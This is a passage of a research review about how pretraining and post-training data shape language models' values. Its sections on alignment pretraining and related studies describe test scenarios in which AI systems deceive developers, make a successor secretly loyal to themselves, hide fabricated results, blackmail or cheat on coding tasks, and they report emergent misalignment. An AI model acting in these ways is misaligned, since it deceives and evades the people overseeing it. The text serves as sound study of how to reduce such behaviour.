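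Marks and colleagues also explain why training might reuse personas instead of building something new. Pretraining has already produced machinery for imitating people with all sorts of goals, and adapting it is simpler than starting again. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. This is a claim about inductive bias, so even a theory that gives the corpus such a large role depends on the training procedure favoring some solutions over others. Studies of model internals offer some support for the claim. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that base models already contain internal patterns for assistant-like characters, and *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that they contain patterns for emotions.

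One critic in the essay's comments objected that the theory could explain almost any result. The theory's main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts expressing a wish to harm people. The essay's explanation is that someone who plants security flaws is more likely to be malicious. But most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know better, so the theory could have explained a harmless result just as easily. The critic wanted predictions that the theory's supporters had made in advance.

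One of the essay's authors replied that the training examples look much worse than ordinary carelessness, and that the theory predicts only that malicious behaviour will rise above the original model's level. The arithmetic supports the predicted rise. If one writer in a thousand is malicious, and malicious writers are ten times as likely to write a given insecure answer, a single example raises the probability of malice to about 1%, and three independent examples raise it to 50%. Thousands of examples should then make malice almost certain, yet the same author says that broadly malicious behaviour remains quite rare in these models. Strict Bayesian updating therefore seems to predict too much malice. Marks and colleagues themselves call the view that fine-tuning is just conditioning on evidence "somewhat too strong".

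Another reader raised a problem with how the theory explains new abilities. No writer in the pretraining corpus used Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so the probability of a persona who knows it should start at zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. Marks and colleagues say that the model learns a new fact about the assistant. That is plausible, but post-training might then also be able to add values that no writer in the corpus held.

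Post-training may also shape more than the assistant character it is supposed to select. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user was about to flip a coin. The user would ask about dice after one result and ask for help poisoning a city's water after the other. The model had to continue the user's words, so it wasn't writing as the assistant. It chose the result leading to the dice question 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Over many variants of the text, the base model typically chose the two results about equally often.

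Whether the theory will hold for future systems is disputed. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts it as roughly true of current models but points out that no corpus contains a real superintelligence to imitate. A model that became superintelligent through reinforcement learning would have to extrapolate, and its inductive biases differ from those of a human who grew wiser. A commenter replied that motivations from earlier training would probably persist, because nothing forces a model's character to change suddenly at some level of ability. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and expect that much more post-training could make models less like anyone in the corpus.

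### LeCun, Gebru and Hooker

A well-known public argument about data and bias began in June 2020, when Twitter users were sharing the results of PULSE, a Duke University program that turns a blurry picture of a face into a sharp one. Given a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it had produced a picture of a white man.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". PULSE relied on a face generator trained on Flickr photographs, mostly of white people. LeCun said that if someone trained exactly the same system on photographs from Senegal, everyone would look African.

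Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on the ethics of AI, replied: "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias." Gebru thought data mattered. She had helped show in 2018 that commercial programs for classifying gender made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and had proposed standard documentation for datasets. But she objected that explaining harms by data alone leaves out who decides what to build, whom they test it on and who gets hurt when it fails. She said that many scholars had already explained this and that researchers should listen to them.

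LeCun later listed more causes, including a model's feature design, architecture, objective and deployment. But he was still explaining why one program produced white faces, while Gebru was talking about responsibility for harm. A better dataset might have fixed PULSE's picture of Obama, but it would not have settled whether the police should use such a program.

LeCun's technical claim also depends on more than the dataset. A collection of mostly white faces still contains other faces, and a system that matched its data would sometimes produce them. PULSE searches the generator's possible outputs for a face that would look like the blurred input when shrunk. A great many faces pass that test, and PULSE doesn't sample them in proportion to the data. The Verge reported that the artist Mario Klingemann used a variant of the same generator to produce several versions of the blurred Obama photograph,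 some of them not white. The generator could therefore produce faces that PULSE's search had not found. Likewise, in LeCun's Senegal example, "everyone" would look African only if the system always produced the kind of face most common in its data.

In *A discussion of discussions on AI bias* (2024), Dan Luu attacks the excuse that a model is only reflecting its data. One example is Playground AI, an image program that gave an Asian student at MIT a white face and blue eyes when she asked for a professional profile photo. Online commenters explained that most professional photos show white people. Luu compares this to asking a mechanic's chatbot to book a tyre change and getting an oil change because oil changes are the most common appointment, which nobody would accept as correct. In terms of Bayes' rule, the program let the most common answer in its data override the evidence in the user's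 photograph. A representative dataset wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since it would also have a most common answer.

Sara Hooker, then at the research group Google Brain, made the technical case against LeCun's position in a 2021 article, *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*. She doubts that developers can find and label every relevant group, and argues that design choices determine which parts of an uneven dataset a model learns well. Models tend to learn common patterns early and rare ones late, so the length of training and the learning rate affect rare cases most. Pruning, which removes many of a model's parameters so that it needs fewer computing resources, can sharply increase errors on rare examples while barely changing overall accuracy. Privacy methods that limit the influence of any single example can have a similar effect.

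A model's overall error rate can hide a large increase in errors on a small group. If a group makes up 2% of the data and the model's error rate on that group rises from 10% to 40%, the overall rate rises by only 0.6 percentage points. A developer who checks only the overall rate will probably accept the change. Hooker objects that people treat such design decisions as neutral and then blame the data for the resulting harm, even though some designs do much less harm than others on the same dataset.

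Most of Hooker's evidence comes from programs that sort images into categories, where errors are easy to count. It is weaker evidence about opinions, which have no correct label. Her examples also depend on uneven datasets, so they show data and design working together. Some are cases of bias amplification, where a model ends up more skewed than its data. Still, the same mechanism could plausibly apply to a minority view in a text corpus. If that view is missing from a model's answers, a developer could add documents that express it, but a larger model or longer training on the existing documents might also bring it back.

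## Experiments that change only the training data

Researchers test whether a corpus shapes a model's stances by training models in the same way on different corpora and asking them the same questions. Some continue training an existing model on each corpus, while those with larger budgets train every model from scratch.

It is hard to change only the contents of a corpus, because adding or removing documents also changes its size. Researchers who remove documents must either train on less text or repeat some of what remains, while those who add documents must train for longer or leave something else out. These side effects are usually small, but they matter when the difference in stance is also small.

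### Partisan news and Reddit posts

In an early experiment of this kind, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) used six corpora of similar size. They collected left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning text from both news outlets and Reddit, where the "centrist" forums were ones that had nothing to do with politics. They removed text that a classifier flagged as hateful, both to test whether text that is not openly hateful can still give a model undesirable biases and to avoid creating hateful models. They then continued training two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each corpus and gave every version the Political Compass Test.

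RoBERTa fills in missing words but can't write an answer, so the team showed it each proposition followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "endorse" with those of words like "disagree" and "refute". GPT-2 wrote replies, and another model judged whether each one agreed with the proposition. Some replies gave little sign either way. For example, the original GPT-2 wrote about the diversity of women entrepreneurs when asked whether a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker.

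Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. Most shifts were small. On the test's scales, which run from −10 to 10, Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news moved it by 0.64. The largest shift that Feng and colleagues single out came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 (mildly conservative) to −3.03 (mildly liberal). Training on a larger amount of partisan text, for more passes, did not push the scores towards the extremes.

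This may mean that the influence of a model's original corpus is hard to override. It may also be because partisan writers constantly quote their opponents in order to argue with them, so text from right-wing forums still contains many left-wing claims.

The team also split the corpora at Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. Most of the models trained on the later text ended up further from the centre, as expected if politics had become more polarised. But RoBERTa ended up further left on economics when trained on right-leaning Reddit posts from after the inauguration than on those from before it. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model had picked up anti-establishment feeling on the right. That is possible, but the result could also be noise, because small changes in wording can change a model's score on this quiz.

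In a later part of the study, which didn't use the quiz, the team trained four of the partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same labelled examples for each. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the versions made different errors. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the left-leaning news version scored 86.2 and the right-leaning Reddit version scored 86.9. Both differences are less than two points, and the pattern has exceptions (the right-leaning Reddit version was the worst of the four at detecting hate speech against men). Still, the partisan text affected a task that didn't require the model to give an opinion.

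Every version started from the same model and used the same settings, so this is good evidence that training text can shift a model's stance. It is weaker evidence about how much a stance depends on the original corpus, because the partisan text always came last. Later studies of state media also used further pretraining, so they have the same limitation.

### Documents about AI systems

The web contains a lot of writing about AI, from stories about murderous computers to technical papers on how AI systems might deceive their developers. If a base model learns from this material what an AI assistant is like, it may behave that way when a prompt tells it to act as one. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Misaligned behaviour, such as lying to developers or avoiding shutdown, serves goals that the developers did not intend.

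Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. A complete run cost about $35,000. For their "unfiltered" baseline, they reused a model pretrained with the same settings in an earlier project and gave it their own midtraining.

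For the filtered model, the team removed almost everything about AI. Their blocklist caught any document that named an AI company, used a term like "large language models", or mentioned a fictional villain such as Skynet. It also caught documents containing both a word like "robot" and a word like "kills" or "dangerous". The list was deliberately crude, and it caught a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on networking. Filtering removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents, which the team replaced by repeating some of the remaining ones.

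Two more models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well in the same situations. Other language models wrote the documents, nearly 15 million in all, in forms such as research papers, news articles, science fiction and film summaries.

The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current system. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from texts about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered the 2,671 scenarios that came from articles and podcasts, with nearly 3,000 documents of each kind per scenario. The remaining 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they served as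 a held-out test. The team also trained models that received the synthetic documents only late in training.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The post-training results are for models told they were a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Training text | Base model, matched scenarios | Base model, held-out scenarios | After post-training, matched | After post-training, held-out |
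|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misalignment documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misalignment documents in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Misalignment documents at the very end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
| Alignment documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Alignment documents in midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
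| Alignment documents at the very end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

A model that chose at random would make the misaligned choice 50% of the time. So would one that always picked the first option, because the team averaged over both orders. The unfiltered model's 45% is therefore not far from no overall preference. Spreading misalignment documents through training raised this to 51%, but made no difference on the held-out scenarios. The large effect in the main experiment came from alignment documents, which cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%.

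The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to choose answers by their position, which pulls any score towards 50%. This might explain some of its gap with the filtered model, but probably not most of it. Suppose a model makes the misaligned choice 31% of the time, except on one question in five, where it always picks the first option. It would pick the first option about 60% of the time overall, the upper end of the range the team reports for most prompts, but its misalignment score would rise only to about 35%.

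### When the documents arrive

The held-out result for misalignment documents was very different when the documents were added late in training. Adding them only in midtraining raised misaligned choices on the held-out scenarios from 40% to 60%, and adding them in the last billion tokens raised misaligned choices to 68%. The effects of stories about bad AI systems can therefore generalise beyond the situations the stories describe.

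This comparison is hard to reconcile with the simple view that more data has more effect. The model trained on misalignment documents throughout had the same midtraining documents as the midtraining-only model, plus about ten times as many earlier in training, yet it made fewer misaligned choices. Its rate of misaligned choices dropped sharply near the start of midtraining, while it was still being trained on documents about misbehaving AI systems. Tice and colleagues found no fault in their set-up that would explain this, but they ran each condition only once, so chance could partly explain it.

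The team then post-trained every model on the same 2.15 million example conversations and about 270,000 preference pairs, nearly all taken from the Olmo 3 recipe. The model trained on misalignment documents throughout fell to 21% misaligned choices, lower than both the unfiltered model (34%) and the filtered one (28%). The models trained on them late stayed at about 42%. The team suggests that early exposure to bad examples makes bad behaviour easier to train away. If so, a document's effect depends on the training that follows it as well as on its content.

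The benefit of alignment documents mostly lasted. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout made misaligned choices 9% of the time, a quarter of the unfiltered model's rate. Another 728 million tokens of unrelated training on Python code and multiple-choice questions left the models' misalignment rates roughly unchanged. But the documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. All four main models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful medical, financial or sports advice.

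### How far the result reaches

The study's error bars reflect only variation across eight ways of laying out each question, because the team could not afford to repeat the training runs with different random seeds. A second pair of runs could plausibly erase the six-point rise from misalignment documents spread throughout training, but would be very unlikely to erase a 36-point fall. OpenAI has since run a follow-up.

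A bigger worry is that the alignment documents resemble the test. The team wrote documents for particular scenarios and then asked about those scenarios. The held-out questions reduce this problem but don't remove it, because the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same style and two-option format. The team also tried less targeted material, rewriting public-domain novels to include a kind and steadfast AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. Adding these stories in midtraining worked much worse than adding the scenario documents. Tice and colleagues reasonably suggest that this is because most of a novel's words are about plot and scenery. But if the scenario documents had given the model a generally good character, one might have expected the novels to help more.

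Personality questionnaires gave similar results. Base models trained on alignment documents scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but hardly differed on broader traits such as agreeableness and openness. Most of the effect on the darker traits disappeared with post-training. The documents seem to have mainly changed what the models predicted an AI system would do in a certain kind of dilemma.

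The unfiltered model's 34% was a weak baseline. The team gave the same test to three existing open models of similar size. With the helpful, honest and harmless prompt, OLMo 2 made misaligned choices 8% of the time, Olmo 3 13% and Llama 2 19%. OLMo 2 scored in the same range as the best experimental models, though it wasn't trained on their special documents. The three open models differ from the experimental ones in both data and procedure, so nobody can tell from the scores which was responsible for the lower rates.

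Within the experiment, though, changing about 1% of the text had a large and lasting effect on the models' choices.

### What filters take out

Developers mostly curate training data to remove spam, obscenity and badly written pages, not to steer a model's views. But these filters also change whose writing stays in the dataset.

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a well-known web dataset that excludes every page containing any word from a blocklist. The list came from a search engine, which used it to keep offensive words out of automatic suggestions. It includes slurs and pornographic terms, but also the word "sex", so the filter would also remove a page of sexual health advice. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) compared C4 with a version made without this step and found that the blocklist disproportionately removed pages that mention minority identities and pages probably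 written in non-white dialects of English.

Dropping a whole page because it contains one listed word makes this kind of imbalance worse. If writers use listed words at a rate of *r* per word, a page of *n* words survives with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Suppose one group of writers uses a listed word once in 20,000 words and a second group uses one every 2,000 words, perhaps because the second group has adopted an old slur as a friendly form of address. With pages of 1,000 words, the filter removes 5% of the first group's pages and 39% of the second's. Almost all the words it removes from the second group are ordinary ones.

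A model trained on the filtered corpus will learn from less writing by such a group, and most of what it learns about the group might come from what other people write. Filtering could plausibly change a model's stance this way, but a study of a corpus can't establish that without also training models on the filtered and unfiltered versions.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models and found that the age of the documents, the content filters and the choice of sources each had significant effects on their behaviour, and that fine-tuning could reduce these effects but not eliminate them. The paper also describes a trade-off in filtering for toxicity (abusive or hateful language), in which developers may have to choose between a model that produces less of it and one that is better at recognising it. This makes sense, because a model that has rarely seen abuse has had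 few examples to learn from. A polite chatbot and a content-moderation model might therefore need different corpora.

Filtering for quality involves a similar choice, even though "quality" sounds neutral. The examples of good text used to train Olmo 3's classifier were mostly chatbot conversations. Such a filter selects for a certain tone, and some opinions are much more likely than others to appear in that tone.

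### Toxic text as useful training data

Some researchers question whether removing toxic text is the right aim. Li and colleagues (2025) found that toxic material in pretraining data can make toxic behaviour easier to target later, possibly because the model learns to represent the bad outputs clearly. Tice and colleagues cite this work to explain their own odd result.

A model processes text as long lists of numbers, and a concept it has learned well may correspond to a single direction among them. If *h* is one of these lists and *v* is the direction for toxicity, with length 1, then developers can remove that component while the model runs:

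h′ = h − (h · v) v

Removing *v* works well if it represents toxicity and little else. A model trained on only a few insults may represent them along the same direction as slang, anger and jokes, so removing that direction would damage all of these. Training on more examples of abuse, in more contexts, may help the model represent abuse separately.

The base model may well become more toxic, so this approach makes sense only for a developer who will definitely do the later clean-up. A developer who releases the base model or skips the clean-up has trained on toxic text without getting the benefit.

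Maini and colleagues (2025) avoid some of this risk by rewriting harmful material instead of deleting it or leaving it unchanged, an approach they call safety pretraining. For example, a post praising a dangerous diet could become an article that describes the diet, why people try it and what it does to the heart. A model trained on this article still learns that the diet exists and how people talk about it, but it no longer learns the recommendation. However, the lesson in the rewritten text depends on the rewriting model, so that model's stance becomes part of the new corpus.

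### Why adding examples can beat removing them

In the main comparison by Tice and colleagues, removing nearly all text about AI lowered misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Adding good examples without removing anything lowered them to 9%, and doing both lowered them to 4%. After post-training, the extra benefit of removing text was only about two percentage points.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose a corpus has 60 documents about AI systems that behave badly and 40 about ones that behave well. A filter that removes 90% of both kinds leaves 6 and 4, so bad behaviour still makes up 60% of the examples. Adding 900 good documents to the original corpus reduces that share to 6%. Reaching 6% by deletion would require removing about 57 of the 60 bad documents without losing any good ones, and no keyword filter is that precise.

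Deleting text about AI also leaves a model with almost nothing to draw on when a user asks what an AI assistant would do, so it has to extrapolate from text about people, animals or fictional butlers. Adding examples of what an assistant should do trains the model on that behavior directly.

This may be why filtering works better for dangerous knowledge than for behaviour. A model can't easily work out a technical recipe it has never seen, but it can pick up the idea of lying to avoid punishment from almost any novel.

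The content of the added documents probably matters as well. Many of the alignment documents describe an AI system that considers the misaligned action, sees what it would gain, and decides against it. The filtered model's training data contained very little about either the temptation or the refusal.

The comparison somewhat favors adding good examples over filtering, because the team wrote the examples for the scenarios in the test, while the filter was a list of keywords. Comparing a precise filter with loosely related good examples would be fairer, and the disappointing results from the novels suggest that addition might then lose much of its advantage.

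A smaller experiment on a different value had a more tentative result. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, more considerate of animals.

They generated about 3,000 documents, mostly institutional reports and policy papers, in which considering animal welfare leads to better results. None of the documents contains an instruction to care about animals. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on questions about animals with compassionate answers. On a test of 26 open-ended questions, which another language model graded, the model trained on the documents scored 77% and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40%.

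However, the first copy learned from 5.12 million tokens and the second from only 0.19 million, because standard question-and-answer training covers only the answers. The advantage also disappeared after the model trained on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples unrelated to animals, whereas the effect of the alignment documents in the larger study survived training on more than two million conversations. The effect may have been so fragile because Brazilek and Tidmarsh added their documents to a finished model and adjusted only a small set of extra parameters.

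### Models trained only on old texts

Several groups have trained language models only on text written before a certain year, partly to see whether the models can anticipate later discoveries. These models are also the closest thing to a text-based Norman, since their training data comes from societies whose views were very different from today's.

The best-documented example is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Levine and colleagues warn that the model reflects the culture and values of those texts and may offend people, but they did not measure its views.

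*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model Talkie on twelve moral questions from old opinion polls. The team, which included Iyad Rahwan, who helped to make Norman, turned each question into an unfinished sentence, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support her. Talkie completed each sentence with a one-word judgement and then gave a reason. The team sampled 25 answers per question and recorded which side the model usually took.

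Talkie and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave opposing answers on ten of the twelve. Talkie's answers described the death penalty for murder as "justifiable" and interracial marriage as "unsuccessful", the latter on the grounds that "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". On euthanasia and on hitting children who misbehave, some of its answers were in favor and others were against.

The result of ten out of twelve overstates how much the two models differ in general, because the team looked for contested subjects and chose some of them for how far public opinion had moved. The team also tested the models differently. GPT-5.5 avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so the team forced it to choose.

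It is unclear whether these are the views of 1930. Yakura and colleagues compared Talkie's answers on eight of the questions with the oldest available polls, conducted between 1936 and 1969. Its answers matched the majority view on five, which is not much better than chance. However, the polls came years after the texts, and the one on abortion asked about a specific case.

There are good reasons to expect a mismatch. People who wrote and published in 1930 were richer and better educated than the population that pollsters later interviewed, and libraries kept only some of what they wrote. *Chronologic* (2026) adds that compressing many documents into one model may smooth out the differences between their authors. A user who asks such a model what the Victorians thought could easily get a single opinion that few Victorians held.

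Talkie's views were not entirely consistent either. In the same study, 240 people talked to Talkie or GPT-5.5, and those who talked to Talkie often pointed out that it endorsed equality in general but judged particular groups harshly. Many people in 1930 did the same, so Talkie could be accurately reproducing an inconsistent outlook from that time. The inconsistency could also come from combining the views of authors who disagreed.

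Even a strict cutoff date doesn't guarantee that only old text shaped the model. Talkie can name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 because its corpus includes some later material. Old books can contain modern introductions and footnotes, and digital archives sometimes give the wrong date. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides to turn the base model into a conversation partner, but then had a current Claude model judge its answers. After this training, an earlier version answered in listicles.

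Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this with a stricter method in *A Language Model from 1913*. For their model, TypewriterLM, they removed library stamps and catalogue notes from the scanned books. In post-training, every answer could use only words from a passage published before 1914, plus a short list of function words like "the" and "this". The questions still came partly from a modern model. More than 99% of the corpus is books, so the model mainly learned the outlook of people who wrote books.

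The comparison between Talkie and GPT-5.5 doesn't isolate the effect of old text, because the two models also differ in size, design and post-training. A much better comparison is already possible with a twin of Talkie that Levine and colleagues trained on modern web text, using the same architecture and the same amount of computing. They used it to compare knowledge and numeracy, and Yakura and colleagues suggest it as a control for future work. Asking the two base models twelve moral questions would take little work and would be a fairly well-controlled test of how ninety years of extra writing changes a model's stance.

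Evidence from other languages is more limited but consistent. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a classical Chinese model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes Polish models trained on texts from before 1918. When prompted with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase from the period, the models continued like a newspaper column of the time. The larger model wrote a birth notice when given a neutral opening about news from Warsaw. The models could express prejudice, but in these samples they did so only when the prompt raised the subject.

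The two Polish models also responded differently to the same hostile phrase. The smaller one, with 107 million parameters, produced an antisemitic stereotype, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one, with 349 million, wrote what looked like a demographic analysis with invented numbers. It gave a figure of 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines away, a figure of 82,000 Jews in the whole province. A reader would immediately recognise the smaller model's output as prejudice but might mistake the larger model's for information.

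## Experiments that keep the data and change the training

If data alone determined a model's stance, two models trained on the same text would end up with the same views, regardless of document order or training settings. Tice and colleagues came close to testing this when they moved their stories about AI systems to the end of training, but their late-exposure models also trained on far fewer of the stories, and a proper test has to keep the text the same.

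### The same reflections, early or late

Minder and colleagues did this with models of 3 billion parameters, each pretrained on 500 billion tokens. They wrote a constitution of 35 principles on subjects such as honesty, autonomy and power, and used another language model to comment on web pages in light of those principles. The comments are first-person reflections that average 53 tokens. On a page that teaches manipulative sales tricks, for instance, the reflection might criticize the tricks and cite the principle against manipulation.

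The team added reflections to 51.4 million documents, about a tenth of the corpus. Half of this text came from pages a classifier had flagged as harmful and half from harmless ones. The classifier flagged far too much, so the "harmful" pages included a lot of spam and source code. The reflections made up only 0.55% of the training text.

One model trained on reflections throughout pretraining, a second trained on the same reflections only in a final stage, and a third trained on them at both points. Two control models trained on no reflections, and one of these also learned nothing from the flagged pages. All five then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations.

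Over the whole of pretraining, the early and late models learned from exactly the same tokens. A model learns from a token only if its prediction of that token counts towards the loss. In the final stage, the late model went through the annotated documents a second time, but only its predictions of the reflections counted towards the loss.

The team tested the models on two-option dilemmas that the reflections did not target. In one, an AI system discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug. It can report the fabrication or hide it so that patients keep access to the drug. Each option expresses certain values, so the team could rank 16 values by how often the options expressing them were chosen.

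The early model ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the late model and both controls put learning and creativity first. The early model also chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the late one, and 18 points less often than the control trained on the full corpus. The late reflections had almost no effect on these choices, but they made the model harder to trick into helping with harmful requests. On that test, the late model did at least as well as the early one.

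This is good evidence against the claim that the same data always produces the same values, but it relies on one training run per model. The error bars cover only variation between test questions. The model with reflections at both points ranked the values much as the early model did. This is reassuring, but the team built that model from a checkpoint of the early one, so it isn't an independent repeat.

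A smaller version of the experiment, with 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, also failed to reproduce the main result. All five small models ranked the values in roughly the same order, and the early model's advantage over the control in risky choices was only 2.2 points. Minder and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with scale. They may well be right, but they tested only two sizes, with one run each, so the difference could be due to chance.

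The explanation is also less certain than the result. Minder and colleagues argue that values become more deeply ingrained when a model learns them from the start. But the late model learned its reflections while the learning rate was falling to zero, so on average each adjustment used about half the peak rate, while the early model learned most of its reflections at the full rate. The late model's final stage also lasted about 73,000 steps instead of 25,000. These are all differences in procedure, so they don't support the idea that data is sufficient, but they make it harder to tell whether it matters how early a model learns something or only how large the resulting adjustments are.

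### Post-training can reveal a difference or hide it

Before post-training, the reflections seemed to have had little effect. The early model made the risky choice 2.8 points less often than the control and scored 52.1% on a multiple-choice test of the constitution, compared with 49.3% for the control. After both models were post-trained on the same 300,000 conversations, the gap in risky choices was 18.2 points, and the constitution scores were 66.7% and 55.2%.

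The team had rewritten the assistant's answers in the conversations to express the constitution's values in the same voice as the reflections. When they used the original answers to the same prompts instead, the early model lost most of its advantage on the dilemmas. They call the successful case persona binding, in which post-training attaches the assistant to the character from pretraining. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training selects a character already available from pretraining.

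The team also removed every conversation that cited one principle, then checked whether the finished model still cited it. The early model cited it 21% as often as after full post-training, and the control never did. This shows that something from pretraining reached the assistant without help from post-training. The result is weaker evidence about values, because the control had never encountered the principle and could hardly have cited it.

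### Putting the bad examples last

Toy models are cheap enough to train dozens of times, unlike a 3-billion-parameter model. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on invented profiles of people. The profiles were supposed to obey rules, such as that anyone called Bob must be a builder. They call a profile "misaligned" if it breaks a rule, so the word has no moral meaning here.

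In one schedule, the share of profiles that broke a rule stayed at 40% throughout pretraining. In the other, it rose steadily from 5% to 80%, but the total amount of rule-breaking text was the same. The team trained 20 models on each schedule and then fine-tuned all of them on profiles that obeyed the rules.

When the finished models wrote profiles freely, almost none of the profiles from either group broke a rule, so checking only this output would not have revealed the difference between the groups. The difference appeared when the researchers gave the models the start of a sentence that triggered a rule, such as "Bob works as a", and looked at the probabilities for the next word. Models from the rising schedule gave rule-breaking answers a significantly lower probability.

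The researchers looked for the cause inside the models. In those from the rising schedule, the first layer drew more heavily on the word that triggers the rule (here, "Bob"). In the steady-schedule models, the same work was more spread out across layers. A second experiment, on copying either the first or the last symbol of a string, suggests why this might matter. When one task dominated early training, the models used partly separate machinery for the two tasks. Disabling one component cut accuracy on the first task to 2% and left the second at 99%. When both tasks were equally common throughout, disabling it damaged both, and fine-tuning a model to refuse one task made it refuse the other as well. (This second experiment is less clean, because the overall mix of tasks also differed between the schedules.)

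With 20 models per schedule, the result on the profiles is unlikely to be due to chance. But facts about Bob the builder are very different from a chatbot's views on justice, so the result may not apply to them. Concentrating the bad examples late made the toy models easier to correct, whereas Tice and colleagues found their models harder to correct when the bad examples came late. The two studies differ in almost every respect, so they don't contradict each other, but together they are evidence against any simple rule about the best time for bad examples.

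### What survives reinforcement learning

Minder and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. Companies that build reasoning models also do a great deal of reinforcement learning, which could overwrite what a model learned before. Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether it does in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026).

The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained the first on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' stories about well-behaved AI systems, the second on the same amount of stories about badly behaved ones, and the third on no stories. All three then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and question answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't mask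 the effect of the stories.

On Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions, the version trained on the good stories did best of the three and the version trained on the bad stories did worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on questions less related to the stories.

The order did not hold in more realistic tests. Korbak and colleagues used seven tests in a chat format, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to provoke deception. On five of them, the version trained on good stories and the version trained on bad stories scored about the same. The good-stories version did better in a scenario designed to elicit blackmail, while the bad-stories version did better on difficult questions about human well-being. Both did at least as well as the version trained with no stories.

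The average scores of the three versions did not differ significantly in tests where the model acts as an agent, such as coding tasks it can pass only by cheating.

The chat results count against the idea that a model absorbs the stance of its training text, because stories with opposite morals had much the same effect. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may simply have made AI misbehaviour more prominent in the model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. Scores on six of the seven chat tests also improved during reinforcement learning, although the rewards were for solving problems and were unrelated to values.

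Korbak and colleagues' result doesn't show that early values fade, because they added their stories after pretraining had finished. Minder and colleagues also found that late reflections had no effect on a model's choices in dilemmas, so the two studies agree on this point. They disagree about what heavy reinforcement learning would do to values learned from the start of pretraining, which neither team tested.

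The form of the text may matter too. OpenAI's documents were stories and articles about AI systems, whereas the reflections were in the first person and followed the same marker that later introduced the assistant's replies. In Minder and colleagues' small-scale trials, third-person reflections left the model's score on the constitution close to the control's. The reflections also contained about eight times as much text (2.7 billion tokens) as OpenAI's stories.

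One team's work supports the claim that early values persist, but only for models with fairly light post-training. Minder and colleagues also trained their finished models further on 60,000 chemistry examples. The early model still did better than the others, but every model's values got worse.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

All the experiments described so far used text whose message a person could recognise. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a preference from data that has no visible connection to that preference. They called this subliminal learning.

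*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. Researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers then fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes says cats.

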